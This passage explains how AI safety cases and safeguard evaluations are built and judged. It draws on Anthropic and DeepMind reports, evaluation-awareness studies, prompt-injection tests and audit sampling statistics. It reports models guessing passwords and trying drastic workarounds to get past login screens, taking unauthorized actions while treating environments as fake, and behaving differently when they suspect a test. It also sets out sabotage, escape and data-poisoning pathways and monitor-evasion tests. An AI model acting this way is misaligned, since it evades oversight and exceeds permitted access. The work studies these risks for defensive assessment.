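Some safety cases count the model's good conduct as a safeguard, so misbehavior is direct evidence against that safeguard. A company that relied on the agent's training alone cannot point to another safeguard that held, as a company with a working block can. There is also little doubt that the safeguard faced a demand, because every task the model performs tests it.

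How much harm the evidence does to the claim depends on what the developer claimed. Anthropic (2025) published its first safety case about misalignment, the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. It covers the model Claude Opus 4 and concludes that there is a very low but not negligible risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. (METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputed some points but agreed that the risk was low.) The report rests on three general claims:

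1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions.

Anthropic qualified the claim about goals by noting that Opus 4 may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. An isolated bad act is therefore weak evidence against the claim. The evidence would be much stronger if the model pursued the same harmful aim in many unrelated conversations.

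A claim with this caveat allows for isolated bad acts, so it gives little assurance about harm that a single act could cause. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that its evidence gives strong reassurance about harms that would need long, reliable and hidden work, but less about harms from one-off actions. Monitoring and security have to do more to guard against those. A reviewer who finds a caveat like this in a safety case should check that another safeguard covers the acts it allows for.

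The claim about hiding also shows how the two steps work. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model is given a harmless main task and must also complete a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. Opus 4 did poorly, and when reasoning at length it could not stop mentioning the side task. Those results are the measurement, and concluding from them that the model can't reliably cover its tracks also requires assuming that the testers drew out its full ability. Anthropic says it lacks high confidence in this assumption. It therefore names an undercutting defeater against its own test and rests more of the claim on the model's general unreliability and its similarity to earlier models.

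### Nine pathways instead of three pillars

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's original plan for a simpler argument, based on three largely independent claims: the model isn't able to commit catastrophic sabotage, it isn't disposed to, and the company would catch it if it tried. Bowman, who co-wrote the report, found that none of these claims was strong enough alone. With no monitoring, current models could do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out a rare failure in which something in the context made a model depart from its normal character. And no leading developer had all the monitoring needed to make the third claim convincing.

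The team instead listed nine pathways, each built around a key action that could lead to catastrophe:

- broad underperformance on safety research
- targeted sabotage of particular safety research
- backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoned training data for future models
- leaks meant to damage the developer
- escape from the company's computers and independent operation
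- unauthorized copies running inside the company
- sabotage of research at other AI developers
- sabotage of decisions within major governments

For each pathway, the report explains how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, from its apparent goals, from the company's ability to detect and respond, and from anything specific to that pathway.

This arrangement makes it easier to say what an incident means. A transcript in which the model leaks company information bears directly on the leak pathway, but much less on poisoned training data. Anthropic says it is least able to rule out the leak pathway, which is also the furthest from direct catastrophe. The exercise also uncovered safeguards that nobody was looking after, even though the argument depended on them. Bowman mentions an untracked problem with file permissions that turned out to matter for two or three of the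 pathways.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, separates the general claims more clearly. It claims that any model Anthropic trains under its current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It also claims, in METR's (2026) summary, that the company's alignment assessment found no evidence of such danger. A further claim is that the model cannot undermine that assessment. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the claim about training gives a prior expectation, the finding of no evidence is a measurement claim, and the model's inability to undermine the assessment is part of the theory that makes the measurement useful. If Opus 4.6 had recognized a test and changed its behavior to pass, the measurement claim would still be true, but it would support much weaker conclusions about the model.

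### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined this safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so the review was also a trial of his own method, Assurance 2.0.

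DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. It also argues that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers found that the tests supported narrow claims much better than broad ones. They judged that the stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers rated the support by asking Good's question, whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the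 pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work valued the discipline but did not find the outputs directly useful, which suggests that for AI the measure is currently more useful for raising questions than for calculating how strongly evidence supports a claim.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's assumption that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which implied that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They offered two counterexamples in which access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls led to severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost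 over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. DeepMind's paper had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of that, while the reviewers put CrowdStrike's at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. One good counterexample is enough to undercut the inference from "the model isn't stealthy" to "the model can't cause severe harm", but it is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous.

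DeepMind had listed several defeaters but still expected its argument to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Some of their criticism may be too strict, because they applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make one or had written it as exploratory research. They also praised the safety case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

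A warrant that is sound in one setting may fail in another. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products, and treated DeepMind's safety case as a possible part of the company's own. They withdrew the warrant about oversight that the company would have inherited. This was prudent, because even a good argument about how Google supervises its engineers would be weak evidence of how a robotics firm supervises its own.

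### Evidence with no argument attached

Feakins and colleagues also criticize AI safety cases for leaving out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Their example is a published template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and the template places evidence directly beneath it with no argument in between. A reader can see what the testers did and what the developer concludes, but has to guess why one supports the other. If the model later does something alarming, nobody can tell whether the incident undercuts the reasoning, because the reasoning was never stated.

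They propose returning to the methods of older industries, where the argument covers the whole life of a system. Their sample safety case deals with two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while holding others, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it covers measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards.

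Feakins and colleagues describe how a model acquires dangerous knowledge about weapons from its training data, and how further training on human feedback and then additional guardrails each reduce the chance that it will share that knowledge. If the model still gives a dangerous answer, the measures together failed to prevent it, but the answer doesn't show which measure fell short of its own criterion. A safety case that covers only the finished model wouldn't help a reviewer find faults in the earlier measures. The evidence in the sample case by Feakins and colleagues comes from published research, so it shows how a fuller case could be structured but doesn't test whether a developer could complete one for a real model. Anthropic's claim about its training practices is a step toward such a case.

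### Does Assurance 2.0 ask too much?

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in the argument to be deductive, which means that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. They also want the whole argument to be indefeasible, which means that its authors must have considered and answered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

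Critics can reasonably reply that evidence about AI rarely supports a deductive argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts deduction for simple barriers, such as arguing that a system with no external network access can't send data out, but finds it "rarely sufficient for emergent or probabilistic behaviours". It recommends a mix of methods, including generalizing from tests, estimating statistically, explaining anomalies and comparing similar systems. Using comparison, a developer might argue that a new model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks.

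In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment, they needed to be about 99.3 percent confident in every component, since 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95. A complete safety case would have many more components, so each would need even higher confidence to reach the same overall level. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves strengthen the objection by holding that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. They concede that for AI it may be infeasible to find reasons for safety after the fact, because such systems lack the structure and design that could supply them.

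Bloomfield and Rushby defend the standard as less absolute than it sounds. They require premises to be reasonable or plausible rather than certain, though with stronger support than an everyday argument would need. The step from premises to conclusion has to be deductive, because a looser step always leaves a doubt unstated. The argument from two earlier versions becomes deductive if the developer adds the premise that the new model doesn't differ from them in any way that matters for safety. This premise makes the existing doubt explicit, so people can look for evidence about it and count an incident against the premise. Statistical evidence can also be used, since a claim can be about a probability, such as a miss rate below 5 percent. An indefeasible argument can still leave a doubt unresolved, provided the people making the argument have examined it and are confident that it wouldn't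 change the decision.

The discouraging arithmetic is also less convincing now. It came from methods that multiply confidence across components or add up the doubts. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these methods for general use. Their replacement, described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), takes account of how far the supporting claims depend on one another and how they remove particular concerns. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had already cautioned that their own result was for independent claims that must all hold, and that several different arguments for one claim might do better.

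This defense justifies the form of the argument, but it can't supply missing evidence. A developer can claim that a new model doesn't differ from its predecessors in any way that matters, then find no way to establish it. Under Assurance 2.0, that conclusion would count as unsupported. The same is probably true at present of many broad claims that developers would like to make about frontier models. Bowman's team called its document a risk report partly because "safety case" implies, in other fields, a rigor that AI safety hasn't reached.

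Narrower claims are easier to support. Developers can establish today that "the model did not show this ability on these tasks", but they often can't establish that "the model lacks this ability". A developer may still decide to release a model based on the narrower claim. If so, it should record the missing premise as a doubt it has accepted and explain why, so that a reviewer who later reads an alarming transcript can check whether the developer had already allowed for that possibility.

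## What can an AI evaluation show about a safeguard?

Much of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from tests of models, and what a test can show about a safeguard depends on what it measures. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Only a safeguard test is designed to measure whether a protective measure works, but all three kinds of test can produce alarming transcripts.

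*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes testing, which produces evidence under specified conditions, from evaluation, which uses that evidence to make judgments against defined criteria. People who work on AI tend to call both "evaluation". A team that has run a thousand attacks on a filter without deciding what the filter has to achieve has tested the filter but not yet evaluated it.

### Capability tests, and why the safeguards are off

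Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of all three kinds. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards against dangerous uses, some of which are relaxed in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

One capability test used flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that had been fixed in version 148. Testers asked Mythos 5.1 to turn crashes from 50 categories into an attack that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The model had five attempts per category, 250 in all, and built a full working attack in 245. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, did so in 221.

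This result shows that the model can attack flaws like these when asked to and when no safeguard is in the way. It doesn't show that the model would do so unasked. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defenses, so it also doesn't show that a real Firefox user would have been in danger. None of Fable 5.1's safeguards was running, so the result provides no evidence about them.

Anthropic had good reasons to leave the safeguards off. In cyber tests, Fable 5.1's safeguards consistently flag requests about cyberattacks and usually pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test with the safeguards on would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. Refusals cause a similar problem in biology tests by making a model look less able than it is. For several of those tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual harmlessness safeguards, and even that version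 occasionally refused.

To measure how much safeguards reduce risk, developers also need a baseline result without them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from an AI assistant first without its safeguards and then with them.

If a model misbehaves in a test run without safeguards, the result shows how strong the safeguards need to be, but not whether they work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did well enough in the cyber tests that it decided to add mitigations to the public release. If a developer found such an ability and released the model with no mitigations, even though its own objective required some, the release decision would be a design failure. The capability test would only have shown that mitigations were needed.

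The safeguards that contain the test have to stay on. Lu recommends surrounding the test sandbox with an outer boundary that protects real systems even when testers have relaxed the safeguards inside. A separate verifier then uses its own record of network traffic to check whether the boundary blocked a test connection. If a model gets through the outer boundary, a safeguard that was on has failed, even if the testers had switched others off. This is why the 2026 incidents, in which models under evaluation reached real systems, raise questions about safeguards.

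### Propensity tests

Anthropic's main propensity test is an automated audit. One AI model places the tested model in a simulated situation and probes its behavior, and another model judges the transcript. The audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior.

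The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average scores therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the testers wrote, and they don't measure how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

In a narrower test, testers asked models to do tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, but gave them no password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more drastic workarounds in about 20 percent of runs. Anthropic had found that some of its training environments accidentally rewarded this behavior.

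A company that deploys such an agent should expect it to guess passwords when it is locked out, so any safeguard against guessing will have to act. The test doesn't show that such a safeguard failed, unless the company counts the agent's training as the safeguard and required that training to prevent guessing. It also doesn't show how often the agent will guess passwords in ordinary work, where people usually give it the access it needs.

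*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents (2026)* notes that its test scenarios combined ambiguity, pressure to finish and the power to act, so violations were more common than in routine use. It also notes that the models committed no violations as plain chatbots, so a user who had seen only those conversations could easily have concluded that the models were safe.

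Monitoring real use can help show how often an AI misbehaves. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, though that count can include only what the monitoring caught. Auto mode, a set of safeguards, blocked several of the commands involved, which shows that it worked in those cases during real use.

### Safeguard tests

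Anthropic also tested auto mode on agents that use a web browser. The threat was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Auto mode combines probes that look for such instructions with a classifier that approves or rejects the agent's actions. Anthropic built 110 scenarios in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack, so every scenario placed a demand on the safeguards. It ran ten attempts per scenario with and without the safeguards, and a program checked whether each attack had worked.

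Without the safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, spread over ten scenarios. With auto mode on, none did.

The result of zero successful attacks is informative because the testers also ran the scenarios without safeguards. In 100 of the 110 scenarios, no attack worked even without safeguards, so auto mode can't be credited with the lack of successful attacks there. The evidence that auto mode adds protection comes from the other ten. That evidence is good but covers a limited threat, because the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and real attackers may adapt to the safeguards they face.

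In a harder test on coding agents, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan had trained it on those same scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 without the prompt injection probes and in 12.80 percent with them.

The second figure would fail a criterion requiring the probes to stop every attack. The probes still removed more than three-quarters of the successes, so the figure doesn't show that they are useless. It also doesn't predict how often criminals would succeed, because criminals usually don't know the target in advance and risk detection every time they try.

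### What to write down about the conditions

A reviewer has to know how closely a test resembled the deployment before using its result to judge a deployed safeguard. The table lists seven conditions to record, with an example of how each can change a result. The example about tools comes from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance*, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card.

| Condition | Example |
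|---|---|
| Model version | In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 |
| Safeguards active | In the same test, attacks succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts without probes and 2.05 percent with them |
| Prompt | Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and to 99.53 percent with the one used on Anthropic's website |
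| Tools | Models with no violations as chatbots committed some when they could use tools |
| Permitted scope | One of 11 suspected safeguard breaks turned out to be the repair of a security flaw, which the policy allows |
| Number of attempts | On one benchmark, an attacker's chance of success rose from 0.1 percent with one attempt to 1.0 percent with 15 |
| Scoring rule | Gray Swan's stronger attacker beat the probes in 12.80 percent of attempts, but at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios |

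It is easy to attribute a result to the wrong model version. In the coding test where Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests, no attack succeeded against the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rate of 9.26 percent therefore fairly describes the system as tested but is misleading about the new model. The safeguard against cyber misuse also weakened the system's resistance to hijacking, because it handed requests to an older model that was easier to hijack.

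Developers sometimes have to test safeguards one at a time, which risks missing interactions like this. Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. This is sensible, but someone still has to check that the safeguards work as well together as they do separately.

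Records can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labeled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had in fact let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. A log of the settings the system actually used would have been better evidence than a note of the settings the testers intended.

Even if a safeguard passes every test, the results only show how it performed under test conditions. Clymer and colleagues therefore include separate claims in their safety case that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment.

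### Automated graders

A program can score some tests reliably, such as whether an attack on a browser agent achieved its goal. But no simple program can tell whether a model misled a user, and people can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so developers often have another AI model do the grading.

Sometimes the model under test is also the grader. In the ExploitGym benchmark, models must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model may succeed through some other flaw, so a judge checks which one it used. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had carried out the attack. The benchmark's designers had compared this method of judging with expert reviews, which helps, but a model that made a mistake about the flaw while attacking may repeat it while judging.

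AI graders may also favor output from their own model family. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior and varied only the stated author. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of ten more lenient when told that the author was Claude. This difference is too small to matter for most comparisons, and the judge in the behavioral audit was the older Mythos 5, which had shown no clear bias of this kind.

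A scoring rule that misses what the testers care about is a bigger problem. Anthropic says the automatic scoring in one biology test could reject valid approaches and pass some solutions that would not work in reality. Other graders are strict on purpose. In the test of harmful requests, many of the responses flagged as harmful actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A strict grader is useful for finding problems, but it is a poor source for a failure rate because a careful reader would accept some of the responses it counts as failures.

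A second grader helps only up to a point, because two graders can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data. *SayDo (2026)*, a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, used graders from two model families to detect when a model suspected a test. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but that doesn't show they were right. A better check is for people to grade a sample themselves and compare the results. In a safeguard test, the sample should include attacks that the grader marked as blocked, because otherwise nobody will look for failures among them.

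### When the model can tell it is a test

Models can often recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that looked for signs of this awareness inside a model. The signs appeared in about 26 percent of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can therefore miss cases where it recognizes the test without saying so. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used this method with a preview of Claude Opus 4.5.

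Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behavior in tests minus its rate in deployment, and they work out how it affects different claims. If a model did something in a test, the claim that it can do it still holds. An estimate of how often the model does it becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate is below some limit can be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10 percent. If recognizing the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points, and the rate in deployment is 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, which is above the limit even though the test result was below it.

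An average score across tests and deployment can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. One model might always behave well in tests and never in deployment, while another behaves well half the time in both. If the two settings are weighted equally, both models average 50 percent. Running more of the same tests doesn't reveal the difference. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel (2026)* similarly concludes that if a model can infer it is being tested, its behavior in tests can't rule out different behavior elsewhere.

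The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, work by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, and that adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't. But the tasks that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, so suspicion may not explain the whole gap. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

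Evaluation awareness weakens evidence from good behavior more than evidence from misbehavior. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, but if it misbehaves despite that suspicion, it has at least shown that it will do so under those conditions. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse, then went ahead with the hazardous task.

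A bad result can also be weaker evidence of how a model would treat a real system if the model acted destructively because it believed nothing was real. In its analysis of an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model took an unauthorized action while internally treating the environment as fake. A developer could argue that the model would have been more careful with a real system, but that defense depends on the model being able to tell the difference. If it mistakes a real system for a simulation, it could do serious damage.

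The effect on a safeguard depends on where it sits. A block that refuses every command to delete a protected file works the same way whatever the agent believes. Refusal training is part of the model, so a good result for it should be treated as cautiously as any other propensity result. Monitors fall in between, because a model that suspects a test may misbehave less, leaving the monitor less to catch.

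Evidence from real use can restore some confidence. METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

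### Setting the criterion first

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers should define what their safeguards must do before testing them. They should turn each policy about users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for malicious cyberattacks". The institute prefers requirements that also name the threat actors they cover and the assumptions behind them. The developer then describes the planned safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough.

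The company with the coding agent might state its claim in full by saying that the block must refuse every attempt by the agent to delete a protected file, including attempts prompted by instructions hidden in a web page. It would also state its assumption that no outsider has an administrator's password. If someone uses a stolen password to switch off the block, the company can say that this was outside the claim, but it should also ask whether the assumption was reasonable.

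A safeguard can meet its criterion without stopping every attack. Clymer and colleagues set a limit on the expected harm from misuse and measure how long skilled testers need to get harmful requests past the safeguards. They then use a model of attackers' behavior to turn that time into an estimate of risk. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the limit, keeps testing afterwards, and has to act before the estimate rises above it. Under this criterion, one successful evasion isn't a safeguard failure, but a sharp fall in the time needed could be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that such thresholds would allow transparent decisions about release and access.

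### "It was only a test"

A developer who dislikes a result can nearly always find some way in which the test was unrealistic. For example, the scenario was artificial, the safeguards were off, or the attacker had far more attempts than a criminal would get. These objections are often correct, but a developer who is allowed to raise them at any time never has to accept a bad result.

Criteria set beforehand make the excuse much harder to use. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks would be notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic counted both scores as exceeding the benchmark, and took them as support for its view that the model may have reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

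In another test in the same system card, on running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them, and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic must have known before the test that the targets were simulated. If a low score against simulated people would have been reassuring, a high score should presumably count as some evidence of risk. Saturation is a better reason, since it may become apparent only from the scores, but the usual remedy is a harder test.

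A developer can avoid this problem by writing down in advance which results would count as bad and which flaws in the test would void any result, good or bad. Some observations will still fall outside these criteria. The developer can record them, note that no criterion applied, and write one for the next test.

A criterion fixed early can still be a poor one. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic compared the transcripts with its policy and found that the policy permitted everything the model had provided, so by that standard the safeguards had no operating failure. Apart from the repaired flaw, the sessions involved requests that were each defensive or educational on their own. Yet four of the sessions ended in a working attack, after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical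 steps. Whether the policy should cover such cases is a question of design. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Testers could check this by giving such models the same four tasks alone.

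## How many observed failures justify a verdict?

A criterion such as "the monitor must catch at least 95 percent of harmful commands" isn't enough for a reviewer to know what to conclude when the monitor misses two commands out of 60. Either a good monitor or a poor one could get that result by chance. Auditors deal with this by deciding beforehand how often a control may deviate, how sure they need to be, and how many items they must therefore test.

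Auditors accept some deviations from a control, up to a tolerable rate beyond which they would change their view of it. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests a rate of 5 percent or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence about it. With other evidence, 10 percent or more may be reasonable. Auditors can accept these rates because a deviation doesn't always lead to an error in the accounts. For example, a payment with no record of approval may still be proper.

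The standard also suggests accepting a 5 to 10 percent risk of rating a control as better than it is, which amounts to 90 or 95 percent confidence. In its example, the tolerable rate is 5 percent and the auditor tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the control may pass. If there are two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

### Where 59 and 93 come from

Suppose a monitor misses exactly 5 percent of harmful commands. It has a 0.95 chance of catching any one of them, and if the tests are independent, its chance of catching all *n* is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want 95 percent confidence need enough tests that a monitor this bad would get a clean sheet no more than 5 percent of the time:

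0.95<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The smallest whole number is 59. A monitor with a higher miss rate would pass even less often.

The 95 percent describes the test. A monitor with a miss rate of 5 percent or more would pass at most one time in 20. The 95 percent isn't the probability that this particular monitor is good, which also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test.

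If the testers want to allow one miss, they have to add the probability of exactly one:

0.95<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

This takes 93 tests. The table continues the calculation and shows how often each rule wrongly fails a monitor that misses only 1 percent of commands, a fifth of the allowed rate.

| Tests | Misses allowed | Chance that a monitor missing 5% passes | Chance that a monitor missing 1% fails |
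|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 7% |

The 59-test rule requires the fewest tests, but it fails the good monitor almost half the time. Nuclear engineers have the same problem when they run a computer model 59 times with varied inputs and take the most extreme result as a limit, with 95 percent confidence that it covers 95 percent of cases. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this tends to set the limit much too high. In one of their tests, the true value was 1.645 and the estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41 percent too high.

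Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. If they plan 59 tests, see one miss, and then continue to 93 to try to pass under the second rule, they give the monitor two chances to pass. A monitor that misses 5 percent would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time.

The PCAOB's example doesn't say what to do about a single deviation in 60, but the same arithmetic can be applied. A control that deviates 5 percent of the time would show one deviation or none in about 19 percent of samples that size. That is more risk than the standard suggests accepting, so the auditor would need a larger sample or other evidence. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, sets a minimum of 45 items for a sample that tests a control. With no deviations, 45 items are just enough to rule out a 5 percent rate with 90 percent confidence.

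Auditors also have a rule for items they can't test. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), published by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, an item counts as a deviation if its documents are lost and no other suitable procedure is possible. An auditor may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a check that was properly voided. AI testers could adopt this rule for runs that crash or lose their logs, since a crash may result from a command the monitor couldn't handle.

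A developer who wants to discount a miss as a fluke should have to show what was peculiar about it and test for others like it. IAASA sets a similar standard for auditors, who may treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances" and must do extra work to become highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict?

A sample can mislead the reviewer into passing a bad safeguard or failing a good one. Auditors worry more about the first error. The PCAOB reasons that an auditor who wrongly distrusts a control will usually do more testing, which wastes time but still leads to a sound audit. An auditor who wrongly trusts it may do too little testing and miss an error in the accounts.

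OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to judging products from measurements, calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the party that bears the loss. In one example, a factory makes electrical resistors, about 90 in 100 of which meet the specification. The factory measures every resistor and sets its pass line slightly inside the specified limits. Out of 100 resistors, it accepts 84 on average, including one bad one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. For a given measuring instrument, moving the pass line to reduce one risk always increases the other. The factory can reduce both by buying a better instrument, and AI testers can do the same by running more tests.

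If an AI developer passes a bad monitor, much of the harm falls on users and on people who never chose to use the product. If it fails a good one, the developer pays for the delay and the redesign, and users may also suffer if the replacement is stricter and blocks legitimate work. A developer that sets its own pass line therefore has a financial reason to worry more about failing a good monitor than about passing a bad one, even though the public has more to fear from the second error.

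### Fixing the rule before the test

Testing laboratories have to settle this balance in advance. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories, requires a decision rule whenever a customer wants a pass or fail verdict. The rule describes how the laboratory will account for measurement uncertainty. European Accreditation's *Question on Statements of Conformity* explains that the laboratory and the customer must agree on the rule, whichever of them proposes it. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, calls for them to agree before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

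ILAC adds that whoever receives the verdict bears the risk that it is wrong, because they specify the rule. This is fair when a factory orders tests on its own parts. It fits AI poorly, because many of the people exposed to a faulty safeguard had no part in choosing the rule.

The simplest decision rule is to pass anything that measures within the limit, but an item that measures exactly on the limit has about a 50 percent chance of being on the wrong side of it. To reduce this risk, laboratories use a guard band, a gap between the limit and the pass line. If the limit for a cold store is 4°C and the thermometer could be off by half a degree, a rule with a guard band might pass the store only at 3.5°C or below.

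The same idea applies to a monitor that may miss at most 5 percent of harmful commands. Suppose testers plan 200 independent tests. Under the simple rule, the monitor passes with ten misses or fewer, or 5 percent. To keep the chance of a wrong pass at 5 percent or less, the testers must lower the limit to four misses, or 2 percent. The guard band is the gap between 2 and 5 percent.

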